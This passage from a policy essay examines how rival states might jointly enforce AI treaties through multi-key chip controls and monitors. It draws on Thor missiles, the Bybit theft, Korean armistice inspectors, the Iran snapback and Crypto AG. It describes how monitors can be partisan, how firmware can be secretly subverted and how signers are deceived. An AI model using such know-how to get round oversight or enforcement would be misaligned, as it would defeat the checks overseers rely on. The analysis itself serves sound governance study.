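The American officer got his orders from Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, and the British officer got his from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command. Each officer therefore heard from his own government and did not have to take his colleague's word that the other side had agreed. The officers turned their keys at the end of a 15-minute countdown, after the crew had raised and fuelled the missile and entered the target. The crew was British, so the American officer seems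 to have relied on it to enter the right target.

The Labour opposition was attacking the British government for having too little say over American weapons in Britain, so the government wanted a visible veto. An American diplomat reported that London had asked for wording on missiles at US bases that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The United States got missiles within reach of Soviet territory and kept legal custody of the warheads.

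The British veto covered only the Thor missiles. In October 1962 the United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, and a war that began without British consent could still have led to Soviet missile strikes on the English bases. *A matter of joint decision* describes the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. But during the Cuban missile crisis, British military chiefs expected to be told about an American attack on Cuba but not necessarily asked.

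### How firm each veto was

Each launch crew was British except for one American. Twigge and Scott think it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched a Thor against British wishes, but they do not rule out that a British crew could have armed one without the American. The American key normally stayed in a safe, but during the Cuban crisis both American and British officers wore their keys around their necks. One RAF launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. In 1960 another RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American key slot. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles.

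American custody weakened when the two governments decided in May 1960 to leave the warheads on the missiles. An official warned Secretary of State Christian Herter that it was hard to call this exclusive American custody "when the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". By the same reasoning, he added, the British could claim exclusive custody too.

The site's host therefore still had an advantage despite the second key, since its people surrounded the lock. A would have the same advantage over a chip in its data centre that needs B's signature, which is why the flexHEG designers put so much work into enclosures.

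### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always works when the proper authority orders it to and never works otherwise. Most measures that serve one aim harm the other, which specialists call the always/never problem.

Planners first meant to store the Thor warheads away from the missiles, which would have made an unauthorised launch much harder. Getting a missile ready would have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at the central store, or 24 hours if it was at the main base. British intelligence expected at most 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Missiles with warheads already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes, and the governments chose to keep them fitted despite losing the extra barrier.

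A second key makes an unauthorised launch less likely because one more person can refuse, but that person may also be out of reach when a genuine order comes. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Bomber Command in 1962, later said that during the Cuban crisis he kept trying to reach both the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command and nobody answered. One of his senior officers remembered continuous contact, and official records show that the Chief of the Air Staff spoke to Cross on 27 October. If Cross was right, the lines failed before any attack, even though planners had given the Thor squadrons backup routes for orders.

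The two keys also controlled only the last step. During the crisis Cross had 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Twigge and Scott find that he acted within his authority. The American political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign in the records that senior officials in Washington knew.

Crews can also set aside a rule requiring several keys when readiness seems more urgent. According to a Libertarian Institute article that draws on Sagan's interviews, the Air Force rushed the first American Minuteman missiles into service in Montana during the crisis. An immediate launch was supposed to need four officers in two separate control centres, but the crews bypassed this rule. One officer told Sagan that he had a second key and could have launched a missile by himself.

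A later solution was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters a code, which commanders can hold far from the weapon. Nobody can seize a key from the officer on the spot, but the weapon is useless if the code does not arrive. The United States never fitted these locks to the Thors. American officials, including President Kennedy, worried more that somebody might fire similar missiles in Turkey without authority. Control through an expiring licence for AI chips also depends on a message from elsewhere.

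### What a launch key did not have to decide

Britain and the United States were allies with a common enemy and a shared plan of attack. Their officers checked that an order was genuine and did not judge whether anyone had broken an agreement. If a Thor officer refused to turn his key, the missile stayed on the ground, which is what both governments wanted on an ordinary day. With an AI enforcer, one of the key holders would often be the accused state, and the breach would continue if that state refused to approve a penalty.

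The Thor record shows that two governments can run joint physical control every day for several years. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, who would have stronger reasons than the RAF to look for ways around the other side's key.

Thor's officers had little doubt about what kind of act they were approving, but the holder of a digital key signs a string of numbers and usually depends on software to show what signing it will do.

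### Signatures that several people make together

A digital wallet can require several approvals in two ways. In a multi-signature wallet, each person has a complete key and signs separately. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, checks the signatures and releases the money when it has enough of them. Bybit used this method.

With a threshold signature, several people each hold a share of one key and together produce one ordinary signature, without anyone needing to hold the whole key. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to sign. Someone draws a straight line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 4x, and gives each person one of its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two heights determine the line, so the first two people could find the key as 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One height reveals nothing about the key, because a line from any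 starting number could pass through it.

The holders can also sign without putting the key back together. Suppose the message is 5 and a signature is the key times the message, or 35. The first person multiplies her share by 5 and gets 55, and the second gets 75. Combining these in the same way gives 2 × 55 − 75 = 35, the correct signature. Real schemes use a kind of multiplication that nobody knows how to undo, so the partial results do not reveal the shares. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three signers.

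Both methods protect against the theft of one key. Neither gives any protection if enough holders willingly sign the wrong message.

### The theft from Bybit

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. On 21 February 2025 its staff approved what they thought was a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which the company kept offline for safety, to a wallet for everyday use. Thieves took about $1.5 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

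The attackers started with Safe{Wallet}, a company that supplied the software Bybit's staff used to prepare and approve transfers. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which eleven governments monitor sanctions on North Korea, describes the attack. The attackers tricked one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers, probably by posing as recruiters, and used his computer to reach the company's online systems. They then altered the web page that Bybit's signers used, so that it showed a normal transfer while the message the signers approved handed over control of the wallet's smart contract.

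The altered page was hard to notice because it behaved normally for almost everyone. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) summarises findings by the forensic firm Sygnia. The attackers changed the page two days before the theft, limited the change to transactions from selected addresses, and removed it two minutes after the theft. Sygnia found traces of the change on all three signers' systems. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said that all the signers had seen the same false information.

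The signers had a chance to catch it. They kept their keys on hardware wallets, small devices that can show a transaction's details before signing it. Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis told *Communications of the ACM*, in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the devices. Bybit also had an AI system to detect suspicious withdrawals, but another expert in the article explains that such systems look for unusual patterns, and a transaction obtained by deception may look normal.

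The signatures were therefore genuine, and the contract followed its instructions. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or source code. The attackers needed to alter only one page, because all the signers relied on it. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that they had broken into several signers' devices, which was a reasonable guess when several people had approved the same false transaction.

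In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. The eleven governments reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and reported that the thieves had turned all the money into cash by September.

### Keys in two organisations

Bybit's signers all worked for one company, but theft is also possible when separate organisations hold the keys. The wallet of WazirX, an Indian exchange, needed three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal, the company that looked after the wallet. In July 2024 North Korean hackers stole about $235 million from it.

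An investigation found no sign that anyone had broken into the three WazirX devices, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Researchers suspect that the attackers altered the requests that the signers received, but the exact method is uncertain. WazirX blamed Liminal, which disputed the claim. Two rival governments would have even more reason to blame each other after a false approval, since each could claim that the other had written the message.

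According to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident*, the company had warned of the weakness before the Bybit theft. In July 2024 it described attackers manipulating legitimate transactions through the same wallet software.

### What changed afterwards

Safe{Wallet} rebuilt its systems, replaced its passwords and other credentials, and promised to lead an effort to make transactions easier to verify. According to Four Pillars, Safe{Wallet} also improved its detection of malicious transactions and planned a separate checking tool and an independently hosted copy of the page.

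Other proposals would give signers a second way to check what they sign. *The Bybit Heist*, from the Wilson Center, recommends simulating a transaction first, comparing its raw data with what the screen shows, checking the transaction by another route, and delaying large withdrawals. *Multisig SOP*, a set of working rules, tells signers to allow for the web page being compromised, verify the contract directly, and keep keys on a hardware device bought from its maker.

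These measures did not end the thefts. The United States says North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the October report, bringing its 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The security company Hacken, in its *Bybit Hack Investigation*, attributes 88% of the $764 million lost across the industry in the second quarter of 2026 to operational failures. Hacken sells protection against such losses, and operational failures include more than deceived signers.

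### What a state with one key would have to check

Bybit's wallet needed three keys, but its signers all relied on the same source of information, whereas the two Thor officers took orders from separate sources. An AI agreement could easily have the same weakness as Bybit's wallet if a joint secretariat wrote each message and both governments signed whatever appeared on the secretariat's screens. Separate keys protect a state only if it can check independently what it is approving.

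If the secretariat asked B to sign new firmware for the guard processors in both countries, B's device would receive only a hash, which means nothing to the officer who sees it. B would therefore need the complete source code, so that its engineers could build the firmware on their own computers, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the request. This works only if the same source code always produces identical firmware, so the parties would have to agree on the build tools. If the secretariat supplied the finished firmware as well as the hash, a match would prove only that the hash was made from that firmware.

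B also has to know what the firmware does. At Bybit, the signers thought they were moving money but were giving away control of the wallet. In the flexHEG design, an update can change the list of approvers, so a message presented as a change to a training limit could remove B's vote. B's signing device could read each message itself and reject any that changed the approvers, unless officials had started a separate, slower procedure for that purpose.

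Testing the update on B's own chips first would help, but a test on a few sample chips could miss harmful code. The altered Bybit page acted only on selected addresses, and firmware could likewise act only on chips in one country or after a certain date. B's engineers would therefore have to read the code too.

A penalty requires different checks. Before approving an order to stop the chips at one of A's data centres, B's officer needs to confirm that B's own enforcer found a breach and that the serial numbers in the order match the chips at that site. Both facts should reach the officer over B's own communication line. If the evidence has to stay in a sealed room, the officer cannot see it and has to rely on B's computer in that room, which works from data that A supplied. A's officer would have to make the same checks, even though A's government would have good reason to want the order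 refused.

All this takes time, which brings back the always/never problem. If reviewing firmware takes six weeks and each version expires after three months, reviewers would have to start on the next version about halfway through the life of the current one. A shutdown order is more urgent, because a delay of a few days might let A finish a forbidden training run. The parties could allow quick approval for steps they can reverse, such as pausing chips for a day, and require the full review before destroying chips or changing the approvers. Quick approval would still need the check on serial numbers, so that nobody paused the wrong site.

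The state would also need people who could do the work and reach someone with authority at any hour. Officials who sign harmless updates every few months will be tempted to stop reading them, just as Bybit's staff approved a familiar kind of transfer without checking the device in their hands. A government could test for this by sending its own officials false requests from time to time and counting how many they signed.

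Few states could afford all of this. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share one approver, but those states would then depend on its engineers as completely as Bybit depended on its supplier. They could reduce the risk by sending their own engineers to rebuild the firmware and agreeing that the approver will not sign until those engineers get the same hash.

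## Inspectors chosen by each side: Korea after 1953 and the Iran sanctions rule

From August 1953, officers in Korea had to judge whether either of two enemies had broken a truce, whereas the Thor officers only had to check that an order was genuine. Each side chose half of the inspectors, and a joint finding required both halves to agree, much as if two rivals had each supplied their own monitor. The inspections lasted less than three years.

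The Korean War ended in an armistice between the UN Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. According to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a volume of Swiss diplomatic documents, the UN Command wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The northern side refused, and in December 1951 it proposed inspectors from countries that had stayed out of the fighting. The UN Command named Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. The northern side named Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, which the UN Command would not accept as neutral. In May 1952 they settled on Sweden and Switzerland, chosen by the UN Command, and Poland and Czechoslovakia, chosen by the northern side.

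The armistice called a nation neutral if its combat forces had not taken part in the war, so two communist allies of the Soviet Union qualified. The Swiss also had doubts about their own neutrality. Their foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told the cabinet in August 1952 that Switzerland would be the neutral of one of the warring parties. The government agreed to take part anyway, but declared that its delegates would act for both sides as independent members.

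### Powers, votes and reports

US Forces Korea's *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) barred both sides from strengthening their armies. New soldiers could replace only departing ones, one for one, and no more than 35,000 a month could enter on either side. New weapons could replace only lost or worn-out ones of the same type. All this traffic had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five in the north and five in the south, and each side had to report it.

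The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission consisted of four senior officers, one from each country. It had 20 inspection teams of at least four officers, and each pair of countries supplied half of every team. Ten teams were stationed at the ports of entry, where they could check arrivals but could not examine secret weapon designs. The other ten were mobile and could investigate reported breaches elsewhere. Either side could request an investigation, but neither could use more than half of the mobile teams at once.

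Either side could therefore start an investigation, but a finding needed support from both. The commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present, so either pair could stop its work by staying away. The armistice also had no procedure for breaking a two-to-two tie. Each team submitted a joint report, and individual members could send in their own accounts, but these counted as "information only".

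The reports went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. It had to settle breaches by negotiation, and could not take final action on a report until the neutral commission had evaluated it. The armistice attached no automatic penalty to a breach, so the arrangement monitored compliance but did not enforce it. A disagreement inside a team, among the four neutral members or between the two armies was enough to leave an accusation unresolved.

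Switzerland found that it could not vote independently, because whenever it abstained, Poland and Czechoslovakia outvoted Sweden two to one. To restore the balance, the Swiss had to keep siding with Sweden, and Zala and colleagues quote a complaint that this made them look like the advocate of one party.

### What the inspectors saw

The armistice promised the teams "full convenience of movement" around the ports of entry, but they got very little of it in the north. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), which draws on the diaries and reports of Swedish and Swiss delegates, says the teams could check a shipment only with two hours' notice. They had to check it against figures supplied by the North Korean authorities, because the authorities would not show them original documents. At Manpo railway station the teams checked about four trains a week, and the contents always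 matched the announced figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, toured the station at Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about 30 and found many boxes of apples. Another Swedish delegate told the commission that its teams in the north had "seen and heard nothing".

The southern side was more open at first, and the teams there recorded large rotations of troops and replacements of equipment. But Grafström also found the UN Command careless with its reports, which made its figures hard to evaluate. From April 1954 the Command imposed much the same restrictions as the north. South Korea's government had never regarded the commission as neutral, and around the start of 1955 its police chief urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave, saying he could not guarantee their safety.

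One early investigation shows how the split teams worked. In August 1953 the northern side asked for a mobile team to look into claims that the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross workers in three prison camps. The team went, but the four countries could not agree on what it had found, so they sent no joint report.

In October the UN Command asked for an inspection of the Uiju airfield because its intelligence suggested that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in transport containers after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit by arguing that a side could refuse a mobile team, although the armistice did not allow refusal. When the team finally went, it found no containers. The dispute then shifted to whether fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's flight records, and the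 base commander refused. Czechoslovakia proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war, but Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the armistice commission again received nothing.

At a meeting in February 1954, the Swedish representative asked whether mobile teams should go north only if North Korea admitted a violation. By the end of 1953 the commission had used only four of its ten mobile teams, and it later reduced the total to six.

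Jonsson relies mostly on Swedish, Swiss, American and South Korean accounts, so he gives the Polish and Czechoslovak view of these disputes second-hand. But *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, from Charles University in Prague, supports the blame he puts on the north. It mentions internal reports that North Korea often hampered the work by giving false information and too little assistance.

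Even a united commission would have missed much. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence the north had brought in weapons through places other than its five ports. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites on each side. An AI monitor that covers only declared data centres would likewise miss activity at undeclared ones.

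### The end of inspections

On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior officer on the armistice commission, announced that his side was suspending the rules that let inspectors work in the south. He said the north had filed 162 reports on combat equipment, none mentioning aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. He also blamed the Polish and Czechoslovak members for vetoing inspections in the north, but did not mention his own side's restrictions.

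The northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send inspectors south from time to time, according to a contemporary press report, Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*. The UN Command refused. The neutral commission met between midnight and 1 a.m. on 9 June and recalled all its remaining teams from both north and south. The Swiss delegation soon shrank from 96 people to 14.

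A year later, on 21 June 1957, the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had announced in May that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. The inspections had failed, but their failure also suited the UN Command, whose commander had proposed abolishing the commission in January 1955 because it obstructed his military activities. A chapter title in the US State Department's published diplomatic papers links the two issues. It begins *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* and goes on to the question of introducing advanced weapons. Officials in Washington readily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile, but found it harder to prove that the north had broken the armistice.

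The armistice allowed changes only by mutual consent, so the UN Command's 1957 decision broke it. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn the decision. Sweden and Switzerland answered that the matter lay outside the commission's mandate and that a neutral body could not work unless it was united. The tie prevented a condemnation, just as an earlier tie had protected North Korea over the airfield.

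### What the commission still did

After 1957 the commission evaluated reports on troop rotations that it could no longer check. Both sides still wanted to keep it. Northern officers privately told the Swedish delegation that it was the only obstacle to a new war. The South Koreans no longer saw it as a barrier to rearmament, but feared that dissolving it would give the north a propaganda victory. These accounts come from delegates, who had a motive to think their work mattered, and the American troops in South Korea probably did more to deter an attack.

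The neutral commission was more useful for passing messages, because the closeness to the north that made the Poles and Czechoslovaks poor judges of its conduct also helped them communicate with it. In January 1968 North Korean boats seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. The heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations tried to mediate through their contacts with the north's senior officer on the armistice commission. The talks took eleven months to succeed, and Zala and colleagues give the neutral commission part of the credit for preventing an escalation.

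When communist rule ended in eastern Europe, North Korea lost its reason to trust the inspectors it had chosen. It expelled the Czechoslovak delegation in April 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split in two, and the Polish one in early 1995. Without them the commission could no longer make decisions. Sweden and Switzerland stayed on, and according to the Swiss Armed Forces (2023), five officers from each country still inspect guard posts and weapon positions, observe exercises in the south and investigate suspected violations.

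### When a system works for its builder

The earlier figures for agreement rules assumed honest systems. The Korean commission suggests assuming instead that some systems are partisan, meaning they report what their builders want rather than what they observe. Suppose B accuses A of a breach. A partisan system built by A never reports a breach by A, while a partisan system built by B reports a breach whenever B wants. Honest systems still miss 10% of breaches and raise false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, with independent errors. The last column adds a third system, an honest one built by a third party.

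| Which systems are partisan | Both of two must agree | Either of two can act | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accused state's | Every breach escapes; no false alarms | 10% escape; 1% false alarms | 19% escape; 0.01% false alarms |
| Only the accuser's | 10% escape; 1% false alarms | Accuser can trigger action at will | 1% escape; about 2% false alarms |
| Both | Every breach escapes; no false alarms | Accuser can trigger action at will | 10% escape; 1% false alarms |

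If both sides' systems must agree before a breach is declared, the accused side is protected from false accusation even when the accuser's system is partisan. But if the accused side's own system is partisan, no breach will be declared, however good the accuser's system is.

If there are three systems and both rivals' systems are partisan, A's always votes no and B's always votes yes. The third then decides every case, with its own error rates of 10% and 1%, as if the rivals had built nothing. Both rivals would have a strong reason to influence its builder. If there were a one-in-five chance that the third system secretly favoured A, the expected share of breaches that escape would rise from 10% to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1).

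Requiring both systems to agree also puts an honest state at a disadvantage. Suppose A's system reports A's breaches truthfully while B's system never reports B's. Together the two systems then confirm 81% of A's breaches and none of B's. This gives A a strong reason to make its own system partisan too, much as the UN Command copied the north's restrictions in 1954.

The rivals might not be able to tell whether a system was partisan. If A broke no rules all year, B's system would raise 100 false alarms in 10,000 cases, and an honest system on A's side would confirm one of them, leaving 99 unconfirmed. If A committed ten breaches and A's system reported none of them, B's system would raise about 109 alarms, all unconfirmed. The number of unconfirmed alarms would vary by about ten from year to year by chance alone, so B could not tell the two situations apart.

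Shared errors would make a partisan system easier to spot. If the systems' errors were as similar as those of the American language models Hossain and colleagues tested, an honest system on A's side would confirm about 56 of B's 100 false alarms. A system that never confirmed anything would stand out, although its builder could say it was more accurate.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

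A treaty can avoid deadlock by changing what happens when the parties disagree. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and suspended its own sanctions.

A substantive decision by the 15-member Council needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Iran had broken the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The resolution therefore made the return of sanctions the default. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", which starts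 a 30-day period. The old sanctions return at the end of that period unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief.

Under the snapback, as diplomats call this rule, a veto could only help the sanctions return. France or the United Kingdom could start the process alone, without an independent finding that Iran had broken the deal, and then veto any attempt to stop it. The snapback therefore works like the rule that lets either of two systems act, and it gives the accused state almost no protection against a partisan accuser.

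France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day period in late August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. South Korea put the draft forward in its role as the Council's rotating president, then abstained. Mishra (2025) reports for the UN's news service that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour. Nine members voted against and Guyana also abstained, so the draft was five votes short of the nine it needed and would have failed even if no member could veto it.

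A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months, to April 2026. Pakistan argued that diplomacy needed more time. Their draft also got four votes in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze.

Nine votes might also have been enough to reimpose the sanctions under the ordinary rule, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution. Under the reversed default, they could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

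### What followed

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. Russia argues that the United States left the deal in 2018 and that the three European states had broken it themselves, so none of them could use the snapback. Iran makes the same argument about the Europeans, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the sanctions came back, and Russia, China and Iran say its restrictions ended with it. The resolution allowed a participant to start the process but apparently gave nobody the power to decide whether a state had lost that right.

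That expiry date may also have hurried the dispute. The Europeans had to notify the Council by 18 September 2025 for the 30 days to finish in time. An accuser whose right to act is about to lapse has a reason to use it even if talks might still succeed.

Besides a legal basis, the sanctions needed a committee of Council members to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. Both required new decisions, to which the old default still applied. In March 2026 the United States, then president of the Council, accused Russia and China of blocking the committee's work and urged members to press them to allow a chair. In April Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel. By mid-September the committee still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

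On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations to inspectors. The next day Russia and China resisted a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year.

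| Date | What the Council voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continuing the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions would return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extending the deal by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| March 2026 | Whether to hold a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | The meeting went ahead |
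| 10 September 2026 | Whether to put Iran on the agenda | 11 | 2 | 2 | The meeting went ahead |
| 17 September 2026 | Extending the experts' mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The last three votes had the same count. Russia and China lost the two about holding a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but won the one about monitoring.

*Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, reports that Russia cast its veto because it considers the committee illegitimate, since in its view the snapback never took effect. Britain replied that the sanctions still bound every UN member, and compared the veto with Russia's veto in March 2024, which ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Eleven governments now monitor those sanctions themselves, through the team that reported on the Bybit theft. They can publish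 evidence, but Russia and China are not on the team and have no reason to accept its findings.

The reversed default therefore gave the Western states a legal basis for sanctions that Russia and China could not block. But it could not make those two governments apply the sanctions, and it did not cover the committee and experts who would have shown whether anyone was breaking them. Iran's trade depends on what other governments do, whereas a chip whose rules expire, as in the flexHEG design, would stop working even if its owner rejected the legal argument. A reversed default would have more force for chips, but using it wrongly would do more immediate harm.

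### Whether deadlock protects the innocent

Some would defend deadlock as a safeguard, since a false accusation alone can never lead to punishment if the accused state must agree to the penalty. Suppose that A's system is partisan, B's is honest, and both must agree. In the imaginary year of 10,000 cases and 10 breaches, all the breaches go unpunished, but no innocent case leads to a penalty. If B's system could act alone, it would punish 9 breaches and 100 innocent cases. Deadlock is therefore better unless missing a breach does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful penalty.

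But this result depends on breaches staying rare. If there were 100 breaches in the 10,000 cases instead of 10, B's system would punish 90 breaches and 99 innocent cases, and deadlock would be better only if a missed breach did less than about 1.1 times the harm of a wrongful penalty. A state has less reason to keep its breaches rare if it knows its own system will always protect it. Missing a training run that could give a lasting advantage may also do more than 11 times the harm of a wrongful penalty, which would make deadlock worse even with only 10 breaches.

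Deadlock also tends to end. In Korea it protected each side from the other's accusations for about three years, until the UN Command decided that it was losing more than it gained. The UN Command then unilaterally stopped the inspections and rearmed, and the commission could neither prevent this nor condemn it. The deadlock hadn't kept the UN Command from acting on its own judgement, but it meant that the UN Command did so outside the agreement, and both sides lost what little the inspectors could see.

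But a commission that could outvote one side might have collapsed sooner. If Sweden and Switzerland had held a deciding vote in 1953, the north would have had little reason to keep its half of the teams in place, and the commission would not have been there in 1968 to carry messages about the *Pueblo*. Deadlock is easier to defend in a body that mainly keeps rivals talking than in one meant to stop a forbidden training run.

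Reversing the default is safest where the consequence is small and reversible. Two rivals could agree that an unresolved alarm automatically gives the accuser's inspectors access to more records after 30 days, unless both governments cancel the request. An accuser could still abuse this rule, so the treaty would have to cap such requests, much as the armistice capped each side's claim on the mobile teams. For a penalty that stops chips, requiring the accuser's system to detect the breach in two separate random samples would reduce accidental false alarms, but it would not prevent the accuser from lying.

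The defaults should also cover the people and equipment that keep the agreement working. The neutral commission in Korea rotated its presidency among the four countries, so it did not need a vote to fill the chair. The Iran committee has no such rule, and a vacant chair has stopped its work. A treaty on AI could provide that monitoring continues, its budget renews and each side may replace its own broken equipment unless both governments decide otherwise. Neither government could then end the monitoring just by withholding its consent, but either could still shut the inspectors out, as both sides did in Korea.

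## Subverted monitors and the incentive to sabotage

Both sides in Korea restricted the inspectors openly. A state can also secretly change what a piece of equipment does while others keep relying on it. American intelligence agencies did this with a Swiss company's cipher machines and, according to press reports, with the UN's monitoring equipment in Iraq.

### The Swiss cipher machines

Crypto AG sold encryption machines that governments used for messages to their embassies, armies and spies. More than 120 countries bought them, according to NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*, an interview with the Washington Post reporter Greg Miller, who had obtained a secret CIA history of the company. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned Crypto through a holding company in Liechtenstein. American experts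 designed the ciphers so the agencies could break them, and usually only the chief executive and one or two board members knew. When President Carter hosted the Egyptian and Israeli leaders at Camp David in 1978, his negotiators knew what the Egyptians were telling Cairo.

The buyers trusted the seller and, in part, its country. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, says that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from its image as a neutral state. Foreign agencies can therefore use a Swiss company as cover.

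The secret lasted almost 50 years, although several people could have exposed it sooner. Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen and accused him of spying, and in 1994 and 1995 the Swiss federal police tried to establish who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 but did not tell the police, so they gave up without an answer. The service later used the weak ciphers itself, with American consent, to read other countries' messages. GPDel found that no Swiss defence minister heard of this until 2019. The press published parts of the CIA history in February 2020.

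The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Miller told NPR that the Soviet state would not trust its secrets to a Western company and could build its own equipment. Rivals that build their own enforcers would follow the same policy. But most countries could not build their own, and under a two-out-of-three rule one of those countries would have to supply the third system.

Switzerland seems to have avoided Crypto's weak ciphers because its officials could inspect the machines and influence their design. Buying from a Swiss company was not enough protection, since another Swiss company sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation with commentary, identifies that company as Omnisec, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF. GPDel concluded that the state needs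 enough expertise to check what it buys, and that this expertise cannot be separated from the ability to break other countries' ciphers. A neutral country that could audit an enforcer properly would therefore also know a good deal about how to attack one.

Crypto did not make inspection equipment, so any harm to later inspections is indirect. Prosecutors seized nearly 400 devices from two successor companies but later closed the case. Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss government's reply to the committee, says that the affair did not damage Switzerland's credibility and that other states hardly reacted. But the government had an interest in playing down the damage, and other states could have stopped trusting Swiss suppliers without announcing it.

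### The UN's cameras in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM put cameras in Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories, and by the late 1990s its monitoring system covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors had to drive to the sites to collect the tapes until March 1996, when Iraq agreed to let relay stations send the pictures to Baghdad by radio.

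Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden equipment in the stations to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, which had little to do with forbidden weapons. UNSCOM neither approved the operation nor benefited from it. A separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, intercepted the radio traffic Iraq used to hide its weapons programmes from the inspectors.

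Iraq trusted the relays enough to allow them on its territory, and UNSCOM trusted the experts that governments lent it. The CIA did not tell the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the operation. It did tell their American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. An American official told Gellman that the agencies wanted their own access because they could not count on a multinational body to keep operating as it was.

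There were warning signs. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio transmissions from the ground whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in 1997 asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation but did not get one.

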